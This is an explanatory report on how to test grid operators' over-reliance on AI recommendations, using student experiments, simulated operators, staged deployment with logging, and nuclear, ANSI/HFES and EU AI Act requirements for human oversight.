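A grid operator can often simulate a switching action before carrying it out, whereas a radiologist cannot try out a diagnosis. This should reduce the advantage of experience, because a student can also run the simulation and see that the action would overload another line. The gap between students and operators may therefore be smaller than the gap between novices and experts in radiology, at least for errors that the simulation exposes.

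The simulation gives no such protection if it relies on the same faulty forecast as the advice. Suppose both assume 90 MW of solar output, but fog will limit actual output to 40 MW. The student and the operator will see the same reassuring result, and only someone who doubts the forecast will catch the error. For mistakes like this, the medical evidence that experience helps is probably a better guide. Nobody seems to have tested this distinction, but a developer could test it by reporting errors the simulation can reveal separately from those it can't.

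People also have to run the simulation and act on what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee doctors who assessed breast images with the help of AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the trainees classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Similarly, someone could correctly report that a line will overload and still approve the switching action that would cause the overload.

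The AI in the medical experiments was also wrong far more often than a TSO would tolerate, on 30% of the last 40 mammograms and 43% of the examinations in Rainey and colleagues' study. People tend to check less when errors are rare, so operators could over-rely on the AI more than a comparison with experienced radiologists suggests.

Another difference is that operators can see the new line loadings soon after they switch, while doctors may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. With quick feedback, operators could learn when a tool tends to fail. But most of the tool's advice will work, and after months of good results they might also stop checking it.

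## Can software play the part of the operator?

Testing with a simulated operator doesn't take real operators off shift, and the test can be repeated thousands of times overnight. Researchers have tried formulas that represent an operator's limited attention, models that work through a written procedure, and language models that play a role described to them. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these can predict how often operators accept wrong AI advice, but all of them can help prepare a test with people.

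### The operator as an attention budget

A tool that keeps asking an operator for help becomes a nuisance, but if it never asks, it can lead the grid into a blackout without warning. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition built around this trade-off. AI agents ran a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios. An agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid when its planned actions seemed unlikely to work. Alarms counted for 30% of the score and the cost of running the grid for the other 70%.

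This competition represents the operator as a single number, the attention budget *α*. If the agent sends an alarm at time step *t*, then *α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ − 1. If it does not, the budget recovers by about 0.005 per five-minute step, or 1.5 a day. The budget can't rise above 3, and the agent can't send an alarm when the budget is below 1.

Suppose the budget is full at 08:00, an agent sends three alarms in the next two hours, and the grid blacks out at 18:00.

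| Time | Budget | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 3.00 | Alarm, leaving 2.00 |
| 09:00 | 2.06 | Alarm, leaving 1.06 |
| 10:00 | 1.11 | Alarm, leaving 0.11 |
| 17:25 | 0.57 | Best moment for a warning, but the budget is too low |
| 18:00 | 0.61 | Blackout |

An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and it earns the most points at 35 minutes. An alarm at 17:25 could have earned this agent 100 points if it named the right area, or 67 if it named the wrong one. An agent loses 200 points if a blackout occurs without a valid alarm, and gets 100 if it avoids a blackout.

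The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios. In the eight scenarios that each failed, one agent sent a valid alarm five times and the other four times. Their scores imply that eight of these nine alarms named the wrong area, which is no better than guessing.

Marot and colleagues also added a simple alarm rule to two other agents. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that took no action on the grid, but in only 10 for a more capable agent. With an improved rule, the figures were 21 and 13. An agent that does nothing fails in predictable ways, so its failures are easier to warn about. A good alarm record is therefore weak evidence that an agent would make a good assistant.

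The main omission is that the simulated operator never acts. It doesn't study the grid after an alarm, find a remedy or make things worse. Every alarm also uses the same amount of attention, whether it takes two minutes or an hour to handle, and attention recovers as fast during a storm as on a quiet night. The designers chose these values and report no measurements of real operators to support them.

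The budget can still show that one tool sends twice as many alarms as another, or that it uses up its alarms before the serious trouble starts. A developer can fix either problem before any operator sees the tool. But the rule doesn't represent accepting or rejecting advice, so it can't measure over-reliance.

### Virtual operators that follow procedures

Nuclear safety analysts traditionally estimate error rates and response times by filling in worksheets for a fixed sequence of events. HUNTER, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, instead runs a virtual operator through a simulated event many times.

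*Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of HUNTER. The task module contains the plant's written procedures. The individual module contains factors such as stress, which can change the operator's speed and make skipped steps more likely. The environment module is a plant simulator, such as Rancor. For each step in a procedure, HUNTER has a range of completion times and a basic error probability, and it draws from these at random in every run.

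An invented grid procedure with three steps shows how this works. Assume that stress doubles every error probability.

| Step | Chance of error, calm | Chance of error, stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the line loading | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Select the coupler | 1% | 2% |
| Open the coupler | 0.5% | 1% |
| **At least one error** | **1.6%** | **3.2%** |

In 10,000 runs, about 160 calm operators and 320 stressed ones would make an error. The number doubles because somebody put that assumption into the simulation at the start, so the result is not evidence that stress doubles errors.

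The inputs therefore need to come from people, such as the operators and students whom Park and colleagues tested on Rancor. Idaho National Laboratory's *HUNTER RISA* (2024) reports modelling simple and complex versions of a steam generator tube rupture and validating both against human data. Boring and colleagues say that HUNTER reflects human performance faithfully in various nuclear scenarios, but they are still studying whether it works for new scenarios and other industries.

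One proposal is to use a virtual operator to screen designs. It runs through thousands of variations, and researchers then test the troublesome ones with people, which remains the gold standard. Grid developers could use a similar model to check timing. Suppose checking the wind output, the outage list and the N-1 results takes 150 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. If an operator has three minutes and the times follow a normal distribution, about 16% of checks will overrun. The developer would then know that the display needs to be quicker to read, without having to predict anyone's judgement.

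This approach does not work for tasks that require judgement. HUNTER follows a script, and Boring and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend far beyond work with detailed procedures. Grid operators have no script for deciding whether a recommendation is sound. A developer could write one, such as "compare the forecast with the live wind output and reject the advice if they differ by more than 10%". The virtual operator would then catch every error of that kind, or skip the check as often as the developer had specified. In both cases, the developer's assumptions would determine the over-reliance rate.

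*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) criticises HUNTER for comparing times without considering the underlying causes of error. This seems too harsh, since HUNTER's individual module is meant to represent such causes. The paper promotes a rival method that uses language models and needs only a scenario and a short job description. That method is much easier to set up, but HUNTER's detailed inputs also bring evidence about real people into the model.

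### A crew of language models

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate whole crews. It re-enacted the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, each with three agents based on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

Each agent has a role prompt that describes its character's knowledge, responsibilities, rank and typical behavior under stress, such as deferring to authority. Each round of the simulation represents about ten minutes at Three Mile Island and two at Chernobyl. At the start of each round, the software adds the next events from the historical timeline to a shared conversation. The agents then respond in order of rank, and each sees everything said so far. At the end, another agent reads the conversation and scores it.

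Xiao and colleagues tested for face validity, meaning whether the results look like what happened in reality. A run passed only if it met every criterion for its accident.

| Measure | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that went unvoiced or ignored | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Time until someone identified the right diagnosis or action | 100–170 minutes (138 in reality) | Never |
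| Procedural decisions that were wrong | 25–50% | At most 20% |
| Commitment to a wrong diagnosis, from 0 to 10 | At least 3 | Not used |
| Pressure from the top reached the lowest rank | Not used | Yes |

Ten of 23 valid runs passed for Three Mile Island (43.5%) and ten of 19 for Chernobyl (52.6%). Another eight runs produced scores that the software could not read. If these count as failures, the pass rates fall to 33% and 50%.

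Runs failed only on the measure of wrong procedural decisions, which ranged from 0% to 100% for both accidents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the scoring was at fault and that the pass rates understate how realistically the crews behaved. This argument is weak because the crews had help behaving that way.

### How the moderator weakens the validation

After every round, a moderator agent compares what each character said with the historical record. If an agent has strayed from it, the moderator sends that agent a correction that the others never see. It corrects agents for starting the recovery too early, for dropping a mistaken diagnosis in favour of a more rational one, and for challenging a superior when the real person did not.

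| Behaviour corrected | Intervention rate, Three Mile Island | Intervention rate, Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering too early | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Reasoning too well | 22.5% | 13.9% |
| Challenging a superior | 8.9% | 7.9% |

These corrections push the crews towards results that meet the pass criteria. In the runs that passed, the simulated crews at Three Mile Island took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right answer, within 3% of the real delay, but the moderator had been correcting agents who reached it sooner. The delay was between 130 and 140 minutes in all 23 valid runs. Each round lasted ten minutes, so the crews reached the right answer at almost exactly the same point every time. Real crews would surely vary more.

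The scores for suppressed concerns were even more uniform, at 100% in all 42 valid runs. Xiao and colleagues stress that no prompt told an agent to suppress its dissent. However, the prompts could describe a character as deferential, and the moderator corrected juniors who spoke up. The language model was also almost certainly trained on accounts of both accidents, and the agents had the real people's names.

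Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the norms and social pressures that shape a real crew. The comparison is imperfect because the moderator, unlike social pressure, contains a record of how the accident will turn out. The moderator was on in every run of the main experiment, so the results can't show how much of the match depended on it. In pilot runs without it, the agents consistently recovered too early, reasoned too well or challenged their superiors.

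Those pilot runs may be the most useful result for anyone testing a new tool. A new tool has no historical record, so a moderator could only steer the simulated operators towards what the developers expect. Without a moderator, the simulated operators might abandon a wrong diagnosis sooner than people do, which could make a tool that misleads real operators look safe.

### What people leave unsaid

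People and language models can behave differently even in a short exchange with a planning tool. Ask2Decide, a benchmark from November 2026, has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses, routing vans or scheduling power plants. An AI agent makes the plan, but its records lack some facts, which it has to get by asking the person it is working for. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 people playing the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks.

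When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with only 7% of replies from a language model given just the facts and the rules. In a control room, a reply without the fact might be "No, that won't work", while a reply with it might be "No, the coupler at that substation is out for repair until noon". A developer who tested an interactive tool only on this language model would overestimate how easily the tool recovers from a bad plan.

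Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp. It first picks at random whether to accept the plan, reject it, give a hint or supply the correction, matching how often people did each. It also draws a target length and a maximum number of facts for the reply. A language model then selects the facts, and a second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

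| Measure | People | Uncalibrated simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Average gap from people across 11 measures | – | 0.395 | 0.213 |
| Final plans that were optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

Tang and colleagues calculate the average gap by dividing the difference between the simulator and people on each measure by the figure for people, then averaging the results. For leaving out the correcting fact, the gap is (43 − 7) ÷ 43 = 0.84 for the uncalibrated simulator and (48 − 43) ÷ 43 = 0.12 for CalOp. This measure accounts for about a third of CalOp's overall improvement.

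Calibration clearly made the replies more like people's, but some of the improvement was inevitable because CalOp's code sets how often it leaves facts out and how long its replies are. The comparison also includes replies from the nine people whose behaviour supplied the rates, and CalOp was the best of several versions. Tang and colleagues accept that the average gap does not validate CalOp on new people. More human-like replies also did not clearly lead to more human-like results. The uncalibrated simulator came slightly nearer to the human share of optimal final plans, although all these differences are small enough to be chance.

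The participants were not grid staff or experts in the tasks. To make up for this, they received notes containing the hidden facts, optional hints about which note a question concerned, and a check of each plan against the true conditions, which could show them when a plan was wrong. The 43% therefore describes how people respond to a bad plan with this help. It does not measure how often an operator would fail to notice one. Experienced operators might also explain their objections in more or less detail than these participants did.

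### Finding faults on a screen

Language models have done much better at inspecting interfaces. In a heuristic evaluation, a specialist checks screens against a list of design principles, such as showing the system's status clearly, and notes every violation. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots from a home-rental phone app and a language-learning one. Five experienced designers evaluated each app for comparison.

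| | GPT-4 | Five designers together |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the rental app | 97 of 133 (73%) | 76 of 133 (57%) |
| Problems found in the language app | 87 of 113 (77%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |
| Most severe problems, both apps | 9 of 14 (64%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Reports that were not real problems | 95 | 9 |

A single designer found only about 18% of the problems on average. The designers also found fewer as they went on, while GPT-4's performance stayed steady.

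About a third of what GPT-4 reported was not a problem, compared with 6% for the designers. Some of these false alarms came from misreading the screen, such as treating the phone's own Wi-Fi symbol as part of the app. Others may have occurred because the prompt required at least two problems for every principle. GPT-4 was also weaker than the designers at spotting inconsistencies, some of which only show up across several screens.

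The percentages also depend partly on how Zhong and colleagues compiled the full list of problems. They combined what GPT-4, the designers and five trained research assistants had found, so a problem that everyone missed does not lower any of the percentages. Even so, GPT-4 found many real problems cheaply, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger.

A grid developer could use the same method on a screen that shows AI recommendations, and might find that a warning colour has two meanings or that the text showing the forecast's age is too small to read. The false alarms are tolerable because someone can check each report in about a minute. The method is less likely to find faults that depend on local practice. A model might well suggest replacing ACAT's equipment numbers with names, but it would not have the names that operators in a particular control room use.

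### Predicting what people will do

Spotting a small label is much easier than predicting how many people will misread it. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared language models with 3,431 people from 12 real tests of websites, apps and diagrams. In each of 45 tasks, participants saw an image and clicked where they would go first.

GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of the tasks, but its overall pattern of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. People clicked nine different elements per task on average, while the simulated participants clicked about five. Most simulated clicks went to a single element related in meaning to the task. The simulation often failed to reproduce human misunderstandings, such as clicking a similar label with a different meaning, which are the errors a usability test is supposed to find. Detailed personas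 and a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.2, did not fix this.

All three authors work for UXtweak, whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But other evidence is consistent with it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models in place of people. The models often reproduced the main effect. For example, like people, they set a higher minimum price in an auction when there were more bidders. But they often failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers, including the extreme ones.

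Safety depends heavily on those extremes. Suppose operators take 120 seconds on average to judge a recommendation, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and the deadline is 180 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, about 7% of decisions will be late. A simulated operator with the same average but a standard deviation of 15 seconds would be late only about three times in 100,000. A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the deadline was no problem.

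Simulating different personas, such as a cautious senior operator and an overconfident trainee, may not be a good way to add variety. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four language models to answer two large surveys as people with particular backgrounds. No model predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical model based on the same background details.

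The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. These were surveys of attitudes, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to prompts based on demographic details. But a developer who used personas to compare trainees with senior operators could easily measure stereotypes of the two groups.

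### Where simulated operators are useful

Simulated operators are easiest to justify when people can check their output, such as when debugging an experiment. In the congestion experiment with 40 recommendations, five of them wrong, researchers could first run scripted participants whose results they know in advance.

| Scripted participant | Expected over-reliance | Expected under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
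| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% |
| Compares all the displays with the advice | 0% | 0% |

If the first script does not score 100% for over-reliance, the software is recording decisions wrongly. If the third accepts a wrong recommendation, the evidence against it may be missing from the displays or appear too late. Neither script needs a language model, but one could add less predictable behaviour, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction or opening displays in an order nobody planned for. The researchers can then decide which problems are real and fix them before a student or operator arrives.

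Developers can also use simulated operators to find weak points in the tool itself. An interactive planner should handle a bare "no" as well as a full explanation, and a simulator like CalOp can generate thousands of each. An attention budget can expose a tool that floods the control room with alarms, and a model like HUNTER can show that a check takes too long. For these tests, the simulated behavior has to be plausible for an operator, but it doesn't have to occur as often as it would in a real control room.

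An over-reliance rate measures how often operators accept wrong advice. To estimate it, a simulator must be calibrated with data on how operators respond to such advice, which developers lack. If eight operators each reject one wrong recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. Running a million trials in a simulator calibrated on those eight decisions could produce a rate to three decimal places, but the result would be just as uncertain.

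To show that a simulator can do better, researchers could calibrate it on one display, publish its prediction for a second, and only then test operators on the second. Nobody seems to have done this for AI advice in a control room, and a test with only a few operators could not show whether the prediction was accurate. If the simulator predicted that operators would accept 20% of wrong recommendations and they accepted two of eight, the true rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

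## What must still be tested with real operators, and how?

Tests with students can show that a new display makes wrong advice easier to spot, and tests with simulated operators can show that a check takes too long. Neither can show how a crew that has used a tool every day for a year would treat a wrong recommendation in a storm. Tests with real operators in a simulator can supply some of that evidence, but the rest can only come from cautious use in the control room.

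### What substitutes leave untested

Students can apply only the names and limits that researchers teach them, while operators also know their own company's practices. Fallon quotes an operator in PNNL's simulator training: "We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV", where "230" means the 230-kilovolt lines. Suppose a tool proposes a switching action that relieves an overload but leaves those lines at 243 kV, which the equipment can withstand. A student with a table of equipment ratings would accept the action, but this operator would object. The developer would then have to find out whether 241 kV is a real limit that the tool is missing or a habit that the company could drop.

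Another operator, planning how to restore supply, said the work would go faster with a line from Bonneville, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the US Northwest. A student would not notice if a tool left out the option of calling a neighbouring utility.

Crews are also hard to imitate. In most of the experiments with students, each person works alone and carries out a plan by clicking on it. Koster and colleagues point out that an operator can communicate with only a limited number of co-workers at once. Suppose a plan requires switching at three substations and a neighbouring TSO's consent. Four calls of four minutes each take 16 minutes, so a plan that looks sound on the screen is useless if the overload will trip a line in 15.

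Real operators are also needed to test how rank affects decisions. A regional operator may doubt a recommendation that a senior colleague has already approved, and whether they speak up depends on a working relationship that two students recruited for an afternoon don't have. Nuclear researchers have tested real crews for such reasons. In a study published by the NRC, eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland worked through simulated events, four in a conventional plant setting and four in an advanced one. Crew size, plant type and the combination of the two all affected performance, which testing people one at a time could not have shown.

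Student sessions also end while the tool is still new to the participants. Suppose an operator receives five recommendations per shift and 1% of them are wrong, or about one a month. After a few months, the operator has seen hundreds of good plans and may no longer check the solar display. Then a new solar park is connected before anyone adds it to the tool's model, and the advice is wrong around noon on every sunny day.

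A TSO could test for this by planting the same kind of error in simulator training before the launch and again six months later. With eight operators, though, only a drastic change would be statistically significant. If each operator faces one wrong recommendation each time, at least six would have to go from catching it to accepting it, with none improving (the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, for six operators and about 6% for five).

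Testing whether long use of the tool erodes the skill of running a grid by hand requires real operators, because students never had that skill. An operator who has spent a year choosing from the tool's table may struggle to find a switching action unaided when the tool crashes. CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. To measure any loss, a TSO needs to time its operators on a set of congestion problems before the launch, because it can't collect that baseline afterwards. It can then repeat the exercise each year, without the tool, using new problems of similar difficulty.

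Accountability is even harder to test. Suppose a storm is approaching and the tool reports that no redispatch is needed, because the grid would survive the loss of any one line. An operator could spend €200,000 on extra margin in case the storm takes out two lines on the same towers. A student has little reason to spend the money, whereas accountability could push an operator towards either spending it or saving it.

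Even real operators don't have to answer for a simulated blackout. A tester can partly recreate that accountability by asking them to record each decision in their usual log and defend it to a shift supervisor.

Rare emergencies combine several of these problems. Suppose a storm takes out two lines while a third is down for maintenance. Alarms fill the screens, telephones ring, and the tool is still using a model that includes one of the lost lines. Students could face the same events on a laptop, but they have little sense of what a normal grid looks like. One operator in Fallon's training reacted to a diagram by saying, "All of the disconnects are open. That's not normal." Fallon also found that alarms were harder to manage because operators rotate between stations, and suggested uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm. Few operators will have worked through such a storm,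 so this test belongs in a training simulator too.

### Where the expert hours should go

Suppose a TSO has eight operators who will use the congestion adviser whose new display lists the assumptions behind each recommendation. The 72 engineering students described earlier compare the old and new displays, so mistakes in the design of that experiment take up no operator time.

Next, a retired operator and a trainer each spend two hours reviewing the better display, looking for faults that only someone from the field would recognise. They say aloud what they would check, whom they would call and what would make them refuse. They might find a missing voltage limit, an action that no operator would take, or labels as awkward as ACAT's equipment numbers. The trainer's knowledge is current, and the retired operator has no stake in the project. Neither will be a user of the tool, so all eight operators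 will see the cases for the first time in the final test.

Each operator then attends a single three-hour session.

| Minutes | What the operator does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Judges ten recommendations, of which the eighth is a wrong one that the students also received | Comparison with students |
| 35 | Judges a plan that relies on a wind farm known to miss its forecast, and another that looks like the usual remedy but is unsafe today | Local knowledge, and habits that could mislead |
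| 40 | Organises a plan that needs four telephone calls, with a regional operator at the next desk | Crew communication and authority |
| 30 | Handles a storm in which the adviser crashes | Emergencies and manual skill |
| 30 | Watches a replay and explains each decision | Reasons |

Operators first do the tasks used to compare them with students, before a planted error makes them more alert to mistakes. Results from the later tasks may overstate what operators would catch on an ordinary night because of this added alertness.

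These sessions take 24 hours of the eight operators' time, plus 40 minutes from a regional colleague in each session. Running the full student experiment with the same eight operators would take about 27 hours and leave out the wind farm, the telephone calls and the storm.

The sessions can't measure the rate of over-reliance precisely. Even if none of the eight operators over-relied on the advice, the upper bound on the rate would still be 31%. But if five of the eight trust the wind farm, the TSO has found a serious problem. If several operators reject advice that every student thought was obviously right, the developers should ask them why before changing anything.

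### Combining student and operator results

Suppose 60 students and eight operators each receive the same wrong recommendation, and 24 students (40%) and one operator (12.5%) accept it. The TSO wants a single estimate of how often its operators would accept such advice.

One way to calculate this is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After *a* acceptances in *n* cases, the estimate is then (*a* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If each student case counts as a fraction *w* of an operator case, the estimate becomes

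(1 + 24*w* + 1) ÷ (8 + 60*w* + 2)

With *w* = 0, only the operators count, and the estimate is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. With *w* = 1, students and operators count equally, and the estimate is 26 ÷ 70, or about 37%. With *w* = 0.1, it is 4.4 ÷ 16 = 27.5%.

| Weight of a student case | Estimated acceptance rate | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3–48% | 30% |
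| 0.1 | 27.5% | 9–51% | about 55% |
| 1 | 37% | 26–49% | 99% |

If the TSO rejected any tool with an estimate above 25%, it would approve this one based on the operators' results alone but reject it if student cases were included with a weight of one tenth. The decision would therefore depend on the weight chosen for the student cases.

The results can't determine that number. If operators had the students' 40% acceptance rate, there would still be an 11% chance that at most one of the eight would accept the advice. The data are therefore compatible both with operators who behave like students and with operators who are far more careful.

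With a weight of 0.1, results from ten students count as much as results from one operator. No published experiment on AI advice in a control room supports that figure, or any other, so whoever uses it has to justify it. A higher weight would be justified if students and operators had accepted similar shares of the same kind of error in earlier tests. The weight should be zero for an error that only someone with local knowledge would notice. The TSO should choose the weight before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick one because it allows the launch. It should also publish the estimates for other weights, as in the table.

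If students accept more wrong advice than operators do, they bias the estimate upwards at any weight above zero, and recruiting more of them increases the bias. With 600 students, a 40% acceptance rate and a weight of 0.1, the estimate would be 37%, the same as if the original 60 had counted in full. One remedy is to cap the students' total weight. If all 60 together count for no more than the eight operators, the estimate is about 29%, and adding more students with the same acceptance rate doesn't change it.

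A better method would use earlier tests to estimate how much students and operators usually differ, then correct for that difference, but nobody seems to have published such tests. Until someone does, it is safer to use student results mainly to choose between displays and to report operators' acceptance rates separately, even if the uncertainty intervals are wide.

### Replaying past cases

Developers can test how well a tool works on old data before it influences a live grid. They give it the past year's forecasts and outage lists exactly as they stood at the time, and compare its advice with what the operators did. If they used the wind output measured later instead of the forecasts, the tool would have information that the operators could not have had.

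Suppose the year had 300 days with congestion, and the tool's recommendations matched the operators' actions on 240 of them. A trainer could review the 60 days when they differed and a random sample of 30 days when they matched, because the tool and the operators may sometimes have made the same mistake. The archive shows only the results of the operators' own actions, so developers have to simulate what the tool's alternative would have done. They should also test the tool on days without congestion, to find out whether it recommends switching when none is needed.

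### Running beside the control room

Next, the tool runs on live data, but its advice goes into a log that nobody on shift can see. This reveals problems that may not appear in tidy archived data, such as late forecasts, missing measurements, and calculations that finish too late to act on.

Five recommendations a day add up to 450 over 90 days. If none of them is dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice is about 0.7%. The real uncertainty is larger, because one faulty forecast can spoil several recommendations in a row and three months don't include every season.

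This stage doesn't test reliance, since the operators never see the advice. A TSO could learn a little by asking an off-shift operator to judge some of the advice, with access to the live displays but no power to act.

### Limited use with logging

The operators then see the advice, but only in one region, on day shifts when a colleague can check it, and for actions they can quickly reverse. They still run their usual power-flow check before switching.

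The software logs each recommendation, the forecast behind it, the displays the operator opened, the decision, how long it took and a brief reason for any rejection. Engineers later recalculate each case with measured data to identify the wrong recommendations. They need to separate errors the operator could have seen at the time from those visible only in hindsight.

Nobody should plant errors in a live control room, so wrong advice will be scarce. If 2% of 450 recommendations are wrong, the TSO will have only nine cases to learn from. But those cases will involve real operators with real responsibility, which was not possible at any earlier stage.

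Picault and Goubet plan a similar progression for the language-model agents connected to RTE's simulation software. Developers first test the software tools without an agent, then test whether agents can use them to complete whole studies. User studies and focus groups with early adopters at RTE come last. This order is sensible because it removes technical faults before they waste users' time. But early adopters are probably keener on the agents than their colleagues. The planned feedback covers usefulness, explainability and control, so RTE would also need to count how often users accept a wrong result.

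### When to stop

Before the launch, the TSO should write down what would make it withdraw the tool and name someone on every shift with the authority to withdraw it. It should do this early because, after months of work and a public announcement, people will find reasons to treat a bad week as an exception.

Some events should be enough on their own, such as a switching action that broke the N-1 rule without anyone noticing, or a display that showed yesterday's forecast as today's. Over-reliance needs to be measured by counting how many wrong recommendations operators accept. Suppose the TSO expects nine wrong recommendations during the trial and considers an acceptance rate of 10% tolerable and 40% dangerous.

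| Rule | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 10% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause after the second wrong recommendation accepted | 23% | 93% |
| Pause after the third | 5% | 77% |

These figures assume that the decisions are independent. The stricter rule seems better because an unnecessary pause only returns operators to the way they worked before. That is true only while they can still work without the tool, which is a good reason to schedule regular weeks without it. Those weeks would keep operators in practice and provide a comparison with the weeks when they have the tool.

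### Nuclear guidance on test participants

The NRC's review guide for nuclear plants, NUREG-0711, seems to be more specific about testing than any rule for grid control rooms. It includes criteria for integrated system validation. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, 2021) defines this as performance-based testing of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation. Testing the software alone does not meet this definition.

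The guide calls for participants who represent the system's users, meaning licensed operators and not engineers or trainers. Their experience should vary as it does in the real workforce, and the tests should cover both normal and minimum crews. Under the guide, applicants should also avoid people from the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for being especially good.

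Neither of the main grid evaluations would count as a validation under the nuclear criteria. The engineer who tested ACAT was not a working operator, and the GridOptions researchers picked two of their three second-wave participants for their strong performance. Both studies aimed to improve a tool, while the criteria apply to a finished design, so this is not a criticism of either. But a TSO should not present studies like these as proof that a tool is ready.

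The NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, a separate report on method, lists four requirements for inferring real performance from a test: the test must represent the system, its measures must represent performance, its design must be sound, and its statistical conclusions must be valid. A grid trial could fail the first by using a simulator without telephones, and the second by measuring usability instead of the rate of over-reliance. It could fail the third by running conditions in a fixed order, so that the effect of practice is mistaken for improvement, and the fourth by reporting a failure rate of zero after only eight results without a failure.

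### The human readiness scale

The standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 defines a scale from 1 to 9 for how ready a technology is for people to use. Engineers use a similar scale for technical readiness, but a tool can score high on that scale even if its users can't work with it.

| Level | What developers have completed |
|---|---|
| 5 | User evaluation of prototypes in realistic simulations |
| 6 | An interface refined with the help of high-fidelity simulation and performance measures |
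| 7 | Tests of the interface in the operational environment, with representative users |
| 8 | Tests and approval of the whole system, people included, in real operations |
| 9 | Successful use across the full range of conditions, with systematic monitoring |

According to HFES, the human factors society behind the standard, developers should start involving representative users by level 5 at the latest. The student experiment can therefore inform the design, but the TSO's own operators must take part by the time developers test prototypes in realistic simulations. Limited use with logging corresponds roughly to levels 7 and 8. Loss of skill and other effects of months of exposure can be observed only at level 9, so the TSO has to keep measuring after the tool is in normal use.

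The scale is a useful checklist, but it does not specify a number of participants or an acceptable error rate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* notes that the standard must be reaffirmed or reviewed every five years, so it may change soon.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act could make human oversight of some grid tools a legal duty. It places extra obligations on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

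Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how many operators must take part in a test or how much over-reliance is acceptable. Standards could supply these details, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared.

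It is also unclear which control room tools count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or optimisation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A congestion adviser could fit either description, because it is used to reduce redispatch costs but a wrong switching action could start a cascading failure.

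The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of draft examples, classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But it excludes software that detects anomalies for an operator to check, on the grounds that this only enriches the decision. Many tools would fit both descriptions, so the list does not settle whether they are high-risk.

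The list also excludes a system that warns the control centre of impending outages, partly on the grounds that a false warning does not create an outage. This is true, but the system can also miss an outage. Operators who have had reliable warnings for a year may look less carefully for themselves, and it could then do harm if the system fails to warn them. If the final guidelines keep this reasoning, the rule on automation bias might not cover the tools most likely to make operators complacent.

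McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, describes two other conditions that narrow the law. The law applies only if the organisation using the tool is officially designated as a "critical entity". Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. GridOptions might therefore remain outside the rules for years, even if regulators classify such tools as high-risk. Picault and Goubet write that the Act mandates human oversight for critical infrastructure, but under the draft guidelines many tools for grid studies would probably be exempt.

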